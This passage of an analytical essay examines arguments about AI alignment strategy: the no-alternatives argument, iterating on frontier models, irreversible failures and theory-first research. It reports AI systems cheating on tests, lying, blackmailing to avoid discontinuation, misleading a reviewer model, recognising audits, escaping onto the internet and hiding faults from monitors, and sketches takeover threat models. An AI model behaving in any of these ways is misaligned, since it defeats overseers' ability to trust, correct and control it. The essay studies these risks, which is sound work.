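In *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014), Frederik Herzberg removes one of the assumptions by proving a more general theorem in which the number of alternatives may depend on how complex the problem is. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, since hard problems may well have fewer solutions.

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, argues that the proof begs the question. Dawid and his colleagues wanted to convince empiricists that something other than observation of a theory's subject matter can support the theory. But they assume that the number of alternatives affects the theory's probability, which an empiricist has no reason to accept. One could justify the assumption by treating theories like lottery tickets, each equally likely to win, as the example with four rivals does. Van Basshuysen finds this suspect, because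 scientists don't draw theories at random and know nothing about the rivals they haven't thought of. The charge seems fair, but the proof still shows what follows for people who already think that fewer alternatives make a theory more likely, which probably includes many scientists.

He also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which imply some background claim. Ruling out one of those five makes the background claim less likely, and he argues that the other four should then become less likely too, although they now have fewer rivals. His calculation counts the same evidence twice. The background claim becomes less likely only because one hypothesis that implied it was eliminated, and ordinary updating raises all nine survivors equally, from 0.10 to about 0.11. The example works if the experiment that eliminates the hypothesis also counts directly against the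 background claim, since the other four can then lose more probability than they gain. The effect of a rival's failure on the remaining theory therefore depends on why the rival failed and whether the same reason counts against that theory.

### Applying the argument to alignment

None of these papers discusses alignment, so what follows extends them, using invented numbers. "The companies' method works" replaces "the theory is adequate", and the alternatives are other methods.

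One problem with the argument is its assumption that at least one theory is adequate, which Dardashti and Hartmann call "innocuous". This assumption is fairly safe in physics, because nature behaves in some way and some theory presumably describes it. But there may be no method that aligns superintelligence, or at least none that people can find in time, and Anthropic's *Core views* allows for this possibility. The companies' method could then be the only candidate and still fail.

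A larger problem is that whatever makes it hard to find other alignment methods probably also makes the companies' own method less likely to work. If advanced models can recognise tests and behave well only during them, for instance, nearly every method that relies on testing becomes less reliable. Dawid and his colleagues, by contrast, take it as clear that a problem's difficulty has no direct influence on whether a theory is adequate. That holds for the Higgs model, since how hard physicists found it to think of rivals made no difference to whether the particle existed.

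Suppose alignment is either easy or hard, with equal probability. The companies' method works with probability 0.8 if alignment is easy and 0.2 if it is hard, so its overall chance is 0.50. A search for other methods finds nothing with probability 0.3 if alignment is easy and 0.9 if it is hard. The search fails. The probability that alignment is easy is now

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25,

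and the chance that the companies' method works is

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.

So the lack of an alternative has lowered the method's chance of working from 0.50 to 0.35. Finding one would have raised it to 0.725, because a problem with one known solution is more likely to be the easy kind.

This example ignores how many alternatives exist, so it leaves out the effect that Dawid and his colleagues identified. Both effects can operate at once. In the table below, the four cases are equally likely, and the averages for easy and hard alignment are the same as before.

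| Alignment | Alternatives that exist | Chance the companies' method works | Chance the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Few | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Easy | Many | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Hard | Few | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Hard | Many | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A failed search would raise confidence in the method from 0.80 to 0.87 for someone who knew that alignment was easy, and from 0.20 to 0.21 for someone who knew that it was hard. Both increases agree with the theorem. But nobody knows whether alignment is easy or hard, and for someone who thinks the two equally likely, the method's chance falls from 0.50 to 0.375. This is because the failed search is also evidence that alignment is hard, which outweighs the small gain from having fewer alternatives. Herzberg's more general theorem doesn't fix the argument, because difficulty in the table is already independent of the number of alternatives. The false assumption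 is that a failed search affects the method's chance only through that number.

### What would reverse the result

In the simpler example, confidence falls because the method works better when alignment is easy and the search fails more often when alignment is hard. A defender could deny either claim.

If the companies' method worked equally well on easy and hard problems, a failed search for alternatives would raise confidence in it by suggesting that there are few of them. An automated alignment researcher might work this way if it could keep going until it solved the problem, however hard it was. But the companies don't claim this, and Anthropic's own plans depend on how hard the problem turns out to be. A failed search could still raise confidence if difficulty mattered somewhat. Given the search figures in the table, going from many alternatives to few would have to improve the method's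 chances by more than twice as much as going from a hard problem to an easy one. In the table, it improves them by only a third as much.

The search might also fail more often when alignment is easy, because people who have a method that works well may not look for another. If the search found nothing with probability 0.9 in the easy case and 0.6 in the hard one, the method's chance of working would rise from 0.50 to 0.56. This may happen in ordinary engineering, but it describes alignment poorly, because the companies themselves call alignment unsolved.

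The size of the change, in either direction, depends on how thorough the search has been. Dardashti and Hartmann write that a failed search is evidence about the number of alternatives only if scientists have really tried to explore them. When a defender asks one critic, who thinks for a minute and has no answer, hardly any search has taken place. Suppose a critic would have no answer with probability 0.98 if alignment were easy and 0.995 if it were hard. The lack of an answer then moves the method's chance of working from 0.50 to 0.498, so it is almost no evidence for or against the companies.

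The reasons for rejecting alternatives also matter. Physicists reject rival theories that contradict the data or are inconsistent, and both are reasons to think a theory false. A company may reject a method because it would take too long or give competitors an advantage. These may be good reasons not to use the method, but they have nothing to do with whether it would work. A company could reject every alternative this way without making its own plan any more likely to succeed.

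*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), by the economist Nicholas Wu, models what someone should do when failure might mean either a bad idea or a hard problem. The solver divides their effort among the approaches they have and can spend resources to think up new ones. Each approach is valid or flawed independently of the others, but all face the same unknown difficulty, and on a hard problem even a valid approach tends to take longer to succeed. Unsuccessful effort on one approach therefore changes the solver's view of every other approach. Wu gives building artificial general intelligence as one example of such a problem, though not aligning it.

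Wu finds that a solver who doesn't know how hard the problem is should alternate between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones. If they knew the difficulty, they would never go back. As time passes, they should also put more effort into existing approaches before thinking up a new one. This gives the companies some reason to persist with a method that hasn't yet succeeded, and MIRI some reason to revisit research directions it dropped for moving too slowly. But Wu's solver loses only time and the effort of thinking up approaches. No approach in Wu's model can cause a disaster when it fails, so the case for persisting fits work on paper or on weak AI systems better than training a dangerous one.

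Even Dawid argues, in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020), that taking this kind of evidence seriously is a reason to pursue alternative research programmes rather than suppress them. A company that wanted to cite the lack of alternatives in favour of its plan would therefore have good reason to pay people outside its own programme to look for some.

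## Whether alignment can be worked out only on frontier models

A defender could object that outsiders would find few alternatives, however well a company paid them, because they wouldn't have frontier models to work with. This objection rests on premise 2, that developers can work out alignment only by iterating on such models. Anthropic made the fullest case for this premise in 2023, but acknowledged that an experimental approach doesn't necessarily require frontier models, since researchers might have been able to learn what they needed from small ones. Anthropic doubted this because large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly as they grow. It also gave four reasons that were more specific.

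Studying frontier models is different from advancing the frontier, which means training a model more capable than any before it. If every company stopped increasing capabilities tomorrow, today's best models would still be the frontier, and researchers could keep testing and retraining them for years. The rejoinder depends on the claim that alignment research requires advancing the frontier, because critics seldom object to studying existing models.

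### Anthropic's four reasons

The first is that many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. In 2023 this was an argument for advancing the frontier, because no such system existed. If Leike is right that current models are close to doing alignment research as well as people, it is now mostly an argument for studying existing models. It still supports advancing the frontier to study dangers that appear only above human level, but developers would first encounter those dangers in a system able to cause the harm.

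Anthropic's second reason is that some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. These methods need a model above some level of ability, but not necessarily the best one. Researchers who needed a frontier model to try them in 2023 can now use one well behind the frontier.

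The third reason is that researchers need to know how methods and models change with scale. That requires a series of increasingly capable models, which they already have. They can use the older models to predict how a method will perform on the newer ones, then check the prediction. They can't check a prediction about the next model until somebody trains it, so this reason gives some support to advancing the frontier. But that prediction matters mainly to people who expect somebody to build the model, so this reason again relies largely on premise 1.

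Finally, Anthropic argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only large models will provide convincing evidence of it. This may well be true, since people seldom give up a profitable technology because of an argument alone. But a company that acted consistently on this reason would build larger models until it found the evidence and then stop, so it would need to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough.

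Anthropic saw that safety research at the frontier could speed up dangerous technology, but that too much caution could leave the most careful researchers with outdated systems. As a compromise, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company that does this still has a frontier model to study, and it puts less pressure on its rivals than it would by selling the model.

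### What iteration has achieved

The defenders' best evidence is that iteration has been working. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, who had by then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, recalls getting nervous in early 2025, when companies had started to use far more reinforcement learning and some of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on tests of its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that generation would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Leike wrote an internal memo about the problem, which he now says "didn't age well".

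His optimism rests largely on a measurement called automated auditing. Researchers give one AI model, the auditor, a scenario, and the auditor tries to get a second model, the target, to misbehave in it. The target might be a shopping assistant on the dark web, or might face a shutdown it can prevent only by harming people. A third model grades the transcript. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better on it than Claude Opus 4 had in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

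Agentic misalignment is when a model working on its own does something harmful, such as blackmail, to protect itself or its goals. Anthropic addressed it simply, by adding some example answers, some training prompts and some artificial data for the system that scores the model's behaviour. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of agentic misalignment was essentially zero.

The models might behave well only because they have learned to recognise an audit. Leike's team examined their internal workings to estimate how much this mattered, and for Opus 4.5 it found a set of training data that made the model much more likely to suspect it was being tested. After the team removed the data, the finished model was less suspicious and better behaved. If its good behaviour had depended on suspicion, it should have behaved worse. This seems to me the most persuasive evidence in the essay, although it concerns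 one dataset and one model, and the estimate depends on how well the team can detect suspicion inside the model.

Leike still calls the alignment of superhuman systems an unsolved problem. For now, developers can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, he writes, improving a model will feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". His team also spent much of 2025 on hard tasks that lack a clear right answer and made little progress.

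### AI systems that do the iterating

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do the work of finding a cure. They chose ten failures:

- sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief)
- compliance with jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request
- prompt injection (obeying instructions that someone has slipped into the data a model is reading)
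- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research and proposed training methods, which they had to write up before seeing the results. To test each method, they trained a small, openly available model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored the model. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours and could see one another's scores and code. They weren't allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A method didn't count if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

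The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before),

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. With this kind of average, neglecting one test is very costly. A method that achieved 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three tests would have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of zero.

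For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case they reduced misbehaviour in automated audits. When the agents worked against only one test rather than several, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years of experience on average, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers, unlike the agents, couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them. The agents' score was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy results, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result may be better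 evidence for the value of iteration than for the agents' ability.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these they resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their plans. None of the methods reported in the study came from the cheating attempts.

The experiment closest to the companies' plan used a weaker model to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and, with only about 2,400 training examples, brought its audit score to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audits covered only the same ten failures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that nobody has checked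 whether the gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning. An earlier study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. This setup is meant to resemble people supervising an AI more capable than they are.

All this supports iteration better than it supports premise 2. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the models being repaired had only about two to seven billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. The agents repairing them ran on a frontier model, but one that already existed.

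The experiment also creates a dilemma for defenders. If lessons from small models carry over to much larger ones, researchers can learn a lot without frontier models. If they don't, defenders have to explain why lessons from frontier models will carry over to superintelligence. The best answer is that lessons carry over only between similar models, so developers should always learn from the model most similar to the one they're about to build. This is reasonable, but it depends on how much successive models differ, and on whether even a small advance could cause a failure that leaves no chance to try again.

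### When a failure can't be undone

The objection to relying on iteration goes roughly like this:

1. Developers can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can still correct the system.
2. So they try out their methods on systems too weak, or in settings too closed, for a failure to be irreversible.
3. The methods matter most for systems that could do irreversible harm.
4. To rely on them there, developers must assume that what worked on the safe system will also work on the dangerous one.
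5. They can't fully test that assumption without running the dangerous system.

Yudkowsky and Soares put this at the centre of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the two situations "before" and "after", and say that ideas tested before the gap have to work after it "on the first try". *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* adds that a mind may change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, so anyone applying lessons from the earlier mind is relying on an untested theory of how minds change.

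*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) opens with Viking 1, a NASA lander whose battery was wearing out after six years on Mars. Its engineers couldn't physically reach it, but they could send it new software. In 1982 they sent an update to improve battery charging, and it overwrote data the lander used to point its antenna. They never regained contact. They had been able to correct faults for years, but only through a link that one bad correction could destroy. Developers who retrain an AI system similarly depend on being able to stop and change it, and a sufficiently capable misaligned system might prevent them from doing so.

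In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) ties the critical moment to the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He adds "if there is one", and a defender can hope that no such point ever comes, perhaps because people keep enough control over what AI systems can reach. But someone who plans to build superintelligence can't easily rely on that.

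A capable model may also behave well because it suspects a test, as the first section explained. Repeated correction can make this worse. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each attempt to fix a fault has a 10% chance of curing it and a 2% chance of teaching the model to hide it, and the developer keeps trying until an audit comes back clean. The audit eventually does, and the chance that the fault is gone is 10/12, or about 83%. If a more capable model is harder to cure and better at hiding, so that both chances are 5%, the chance that the fault is gone falls to 50%. The developer sees a clean audit in either case, and to tell the cases apart they need a check that played no part in choosing the fix, such as the internal examination that Leike's team carried out on Opus 4.5.

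More audits of the same kind don't help with this. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 scenarios, we can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour in such scenarios is below 0.1%, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. This bound doesn't apply to situations that the model can tell apart from those scenarios.

Some of Leike's colleagues at Anthropic share this worry, while agreeing with him that current models are fairly well aligned. The misaligned models they have fixed so far were easy to catch. Many wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning, and researchers could invent scenarios that brought the behaviour out. Companies have also done little training on tasks that reward a model for pursuing goals in the real world over long periods, such as running a business for profit. Such training could directly reward a model for acquiring money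 and influence and for keeping itself running. A model that learned these goals could sabotage the safety research it was doing and pass the goals on to its successor, without having to take over the world itself.

Even an honest automated researcher could mislead its developers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, which would leave developers confident in a system that isn't aligned. The risk is greatest for work without clear right answers. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided such work by choosing failures that standard tests can measure.

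A reader who replied to Leike explains why checking may not catch these errors. Human scientists catch each other's errors partly because different groups make different mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing an error, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If the reviewers are ten copies of one model with the same blind spots, that chance could be close to 30%. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times, but this helps much less when the same model makes the same misjudgement each time.

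### Whether gradual progress is enough

The objection is that developers can learn a lot from weak systems, but not everything they need to know before it matters. Many people reply that developers can obviously learn from experiment. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post complains that critics keep telling him this, as if he had denied it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give a better reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs. They reject the sharp line between before and after. They think the method that made cars and planes safer, building one version after another and fixing what went wrong, will also work for AI unless it jumps instantly from harmless to unstoppable. They expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in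 others. Microsoft is already in that position, they say, since nobody can just switch it off but it can't take over the world. Developers would use the middle period to find and correct problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without any grand solution to alignment.

This is a good reason to expect many useful warnings, but gradual progress doesn't remove the risk by itself. Suppose AI systems are already capable of irreversible harm, and developers improve them in ten steps, each with a 5% chance that the safety methods stop working. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the developers take twenty steps of half the size, each with a 2.5% chance of failure, the chance is 0.975²⁰, still about 60%. Smaller steps help if halving a step cuts its risk by more than half. With a 1.25% chance of failure at each of the twenty steps, the chance of getting through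 rises to about 78%. Smaller steps also help if developers learn enough from each one to make the next safer. The gradualist case rests on this learning, which requires problems to become visible while people can still correct them.

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could count against. They say the two treat bad behavior by an AI system as confirmation, but respond to good behavior by saying the system may only be playing a role. The essay compares this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. Bringing cookies is consistent with that suspicion, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

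The complaint has some force. People who predict disaster should say what they expect to see before it happens, and it would be a bad sign if years of increasingly capable and well-behaved models didn't lower their estimate at all. But people trust a colleague's cookies partly because they have long experience of colleagues, nearly all of whom could have poisoned someone and didn't. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could take over. AI systems are also retrained until they pass their developers' tests, which makes their good behavior weaker evidence that they can be trusted.

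The critics' main answer is that, for some dangers, a model would have no reason to act until it could succeed. S.K., who annotated Barnett and colleagues' essay line by line in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, points out that no current model could take over or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay adds that being able to describe a strategy for deceiving the training process is reason enough to worry that a future model might use it. The commenter also notes that when researchers do produce such behaviour in the laboratory, sceptics often dismiss the experiment as artificial.

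Both answers are fair, but they show only that present good behaviour is weak evidence about the future. To show that disaster is likely, critics also need a reason to expect models to develop harmful goals, and evidence from current models is relevant to that. It is also relevant to the part of the objection about tests, because researchers can measure whether more capable models get better at recognising tests and whether they behave worse when they think nobody is testing them. If neither happened over several generations, the critics should become less worried.

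The disagreement also affects how a company should act before it is resolved. Because the worst scenarios may be hard to recognise, Anthropic concluded in 2023 that developers should act as though they might be in one until they have enough evidence that they aren't. That position is hard to reconcile with treating several years of good audit results as permission to continue.

### What happened in 2026

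Both sides can cite the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's July 2026 tests. It is close to the middle period that Barnett and his co-authors describe, since the models could harm another company but couldn't do anything permanent, and OpenAI had a chance to learn from the failure. But OpenAI hadn't meant the tests to affect outsiders. Step 2 of the objection assumes that developers know which experiments are safe to run. Here they were wrong about that, and the next mistake could be more serious.

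The incident revealed a fault, but OpenAI's first corrections don't seem to have been enough, since one of its models got online again in September. When OpenAI resumed training in October, the models had no internet access. Such safeguards usefully limit the damage a misaligned model can do, but they don't make the model any better aligned. If a model behaves well only because it can't reach the internet, its developers have learned little about how it would behave with access.

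GPT-6 Astra raised a different problem, because it was harder to monitor than earlier models. Developers often look for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Leike's optimism depends on developers being able to understand what models are doing. One model isn't enough to establish a trend, but if each generation were a little harder to monitor than the last, developers would get worse at finding faults through iteration just as the faults became more dangerous, and audit results might keep improving anyway.

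GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of testing that found a problem in time. OpenAI cancelled its release partly because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Defenders can reasonably say that this is how iteration should work. But the new model was worse aligned even though its developers had more experience, which shows that a newer model isn't automatically a better aligned one. Successive Claude models did better in Leike's audits in 2025, and he credited the improvement to deliberate work on particular faults.

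Cancelling a release also doesn't fix the model. To show that iteration could fix it, OpenAI would have to retrain the model until it no longer showed deception in OpenAI's tests, and then confirm the result with a check that hadn't been used in the retraining.

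## Theory-first research as an alternative

A developer who has retrained a deceptive model needs a way to check it that doesn't depend on observing its behaviour. Theory-first research might eventually provide one. Its supporters seek a mathematical or conceptual understanding of safe AI before anyone builds very powerful systems. They want to know what makes a system an agent, what goals it has, and how it will generalise to situations unlike its training.

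Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every billion uses. A developer who runs a million tests has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, but ten billion uses by customers would produce about ten catastrophes. Someone who could calculate the rate from the model's internal workings would know about the danger before release. Engineers similarly calculate the load that would bring down a bridge. A good theory could also cover situations that no tester can stage convincingly, such as a real chance to seize power.

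### From ideal reasoners to real networks

MIRI's agent foundations programme began with idealised reasoners. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real system does. A computer that hasn't yet calculated a distant digit of π can only guess it, although the answer is already fixed. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues defined a standard for guessing well. They treated a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited loss.

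They proved that a computer program can meet this standard. The program learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7, until it has time to work the digit out. It also learns to make sensible predictions about its own future beliefs, which is relevant to an AI system that might rewrite itself. But the program is far too slow to use, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the theorem doesn't address what a reasoner wants. Agent foundations research doesn't need large trained models, but it doesn't yet offer companies anything to build instead.

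The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leading alignment work at OpenAI, studies neural networks more directly. It imagines a catastrophe detector C, which gives 1 if a model's output is disastrous and 0 if it isn't. The goal in ARC's *Competing with sampling* is to estimate

E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D,

far better than random testing can. This is the probability of a disaster when the model M receives inputs from the distribution D.

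ARC wants to compute the estimate from the network's weights without running the network. A single artificial neuron shows how this is possible. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, the total is also normally distributed. Its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the neuron's average output is that standard deviation divided by √(2π). With weights of 3 and 4, the standard deviation is 5 and the average output is about 1.99.

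ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a 2026 result for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks made of successive layers of neurons. The inputs to later layers are not exactly normally distributed, so ARC's algorithm tracks the main departures from normality through the network. For layers of width n and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to only about n/ε² for a suitable range of errors. At any fixed depth, it is therefore faster than sampling once the layers are wide enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer to run because ARC hadn't tuned the code for the hardware.

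The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. ARC could sometimes estimate a probability a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as sampling N inputs. If N is a million, the event has a probability of one in 100 million, and a million samples would usually miss it.

All these networks had random weights, so they hadn't learned anything. Training can make particular departures from normality much more important, and the algorithm can't yet identify which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. If that worked, developers could train a model directly to lower its estimated chance of disaster, even for disasters that never came up in training. ARC's programme would therefore change how companies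 train and check large neural networks, but companies would still be building them.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano explains that the method would never report that a model is "trying" to take over. A developer could instead use it to estimate how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins. But it wouldn't rise for a takeover that investigators could never detect, and Christiano says that dealing with this case will take further philosophical work.

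### Designs that come with an argument for safety

Other theorists want to change what developers build. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a three-part design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how a system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

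Engineers had already done something like this for narrow systems. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined neural networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and proved that some safety properties held for every input in a given range. Each network had 300 neurons. Frontier models are vastly larger, and nobody has a mathematical specification of everything an AI system might do wrong in society.

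The world model is another weak point, because a proof covers only the world it describes:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong).

If a proof puts the risk of harm within the world model below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, the overall risk can only be bounded at about 1%. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI expect trained models to help write the world models and find the proofs, so they still need large models. They don't have to trust those models, as long as they can check the proofs and people can judge the world model and the specification.

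Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a system without goals, called Scientist AI. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, traces several faults of current models to their training as assistants. Training a model to please people teaches it to choose answers for their effects, which can lead to flattery and to goals that nobody intended. The core of Scientist AI is instead a predictor, which developers would train only to describe the world accurately. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the ways a system can affect the world. They would increase intelligence and limit the other two.

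The predictor would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming that the sentence is true. Users could then ask what is true, rather than what a person would say. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. He also argues that predictors with hidden agency make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. This argument holds only if training doesn't strongly favour such predictors. If one predictor in a trillion has hidden agency, but training is a trillion times as likely to select it as any other, the chance of getting it is about even.

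*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026) gives the mathematical framework for the proposal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a formal safety case. A trained system would still have to satisfy the framework's assumptions. Scientist AI would replace the companies' assistants, but its predictor would also be a large trained model. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Bengio, reports that critics expect the approach to be less technically solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter, because frontier capabilities are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

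### Why MIRI turned to advocacy

A defender of the companies could point out that MIRI, which had worked on alignment theory longer than almost anyone, gave up on it as a main strategy. MIRI's strategy update (2024) explained that it had made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that the field, including MIRI, had achieved little compared with what the problem required. MIRI now hoped governments would agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the halt should last "a very long time", until the world finds a realistic way forward.

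MIRI's disappointment with its 2017–2020 research push is weaker evidence against theory than it appears. Soares wrote that the push had "largely failed", but MIRI describes it as "engineering-heavy". Agent foundations had been MIRI's focus from 2013 and continued on a small scale. But MIRI gives no indication in its account that agent foundations was close to succeeding.

MIRI's leaders had lost confidence that there was enough time. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to find ways to make people smarter first, and then have those people work on alignment. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart wrote in a note to the update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium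 to long term, and that it should do more empirical work as well as theory.

### What the defenders object to

Anthropic's *Core views* warns that people working "from the armchair alone" could easily focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. A supporter of theory raised a similar worry in a comment on MIRI's update. The commenter thought MIRI was too attached to its own framing of the problem, like physicists in the late 1800s who were so sure of absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether. The commenter wanted more theorists who start from different assumptions.

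Theorists have also made some correct predictions. In a 2016 essay, written before the transformer (the design behind today's language models) existed, Christiano said that a large neural network with some simple added mechanisms, such as memory and attention, might reach human level through reinforcement learning. He thinks the essay still describes AI well in 2026, though he is judging his own prediction.

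The complaint that theoretical results don't transfer to real networks is harder to answer. Christiano admits that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. He says explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks, would be a "huge milestone". One of these networks has 432 parameters, while frontier models may have trillions.

The discussion under David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a more specific difficulty: an explanation of a network can't include everything, so ARC needs a rule for what to leave out. Hidden scheming may have no effect on how well a model performs in training, so a rule that drops whatever doesn't affect performance could drop the scheming too. But if the rule kept all such details, the explanation would never be finished. Someone who has since returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers in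 2026 than in 2025, but wasn't sure the critic would find them more comforting.

ARC at least has a way to find out if it is wrong. It measures its methods against sampling, and Christiano says it is prepared to abandon any that scale worse than training does. He thinks that if the whole approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within six to twelve months. This seems to meet Anthropic's request for research that stays in close contact with evidence.

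Even a complete explanation might leave out part of the problem. A commenter on Christiano's post argues that alignment depends on what people wanted, what they misunderstood and who else was affected, and that nobody can learn this from a model's weights. The same objection applies to the specification in guaranteed safe AI. A theory could still help a great deal by ruling out takeover attempts, which are easier to define than serving people well.

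Many defenders object mainly that theory is too slow. One reply is that hardly anyone has tried it, so slow progress is weak evidence that theory can't work. The commenter who brought up the ether guessed that 10 to 20 people had ever developed original lines of attack on alignment, many of them with similar backgrounds. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, part of a survey of alignment research, estimates that between one and ten people work full-time on the kind of problem ARC studies. Governments have begun to fund this work. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind ARC's result, credits funding from the UK AI Security Institute.

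Theory is also too slow only relative to a deadline that the companies help set by racing. A single company can reply that its rivals would keep to the same deadline without it, but that reply doesn't work for the companies as a group.

Theory has sometimes come first when experiment was too dangerous. In 1942 physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this, so they used laboratory measurements of nuclear reactions to calculate that it wouldn't happen, and the first explosion in 1945 confirmed the result. A later calculation was badly wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout reached inhabited islands. Alignment theorists don't yet have anything comparable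 even to the nuclear physics of 1945.

### Whether theory needs a slowdown

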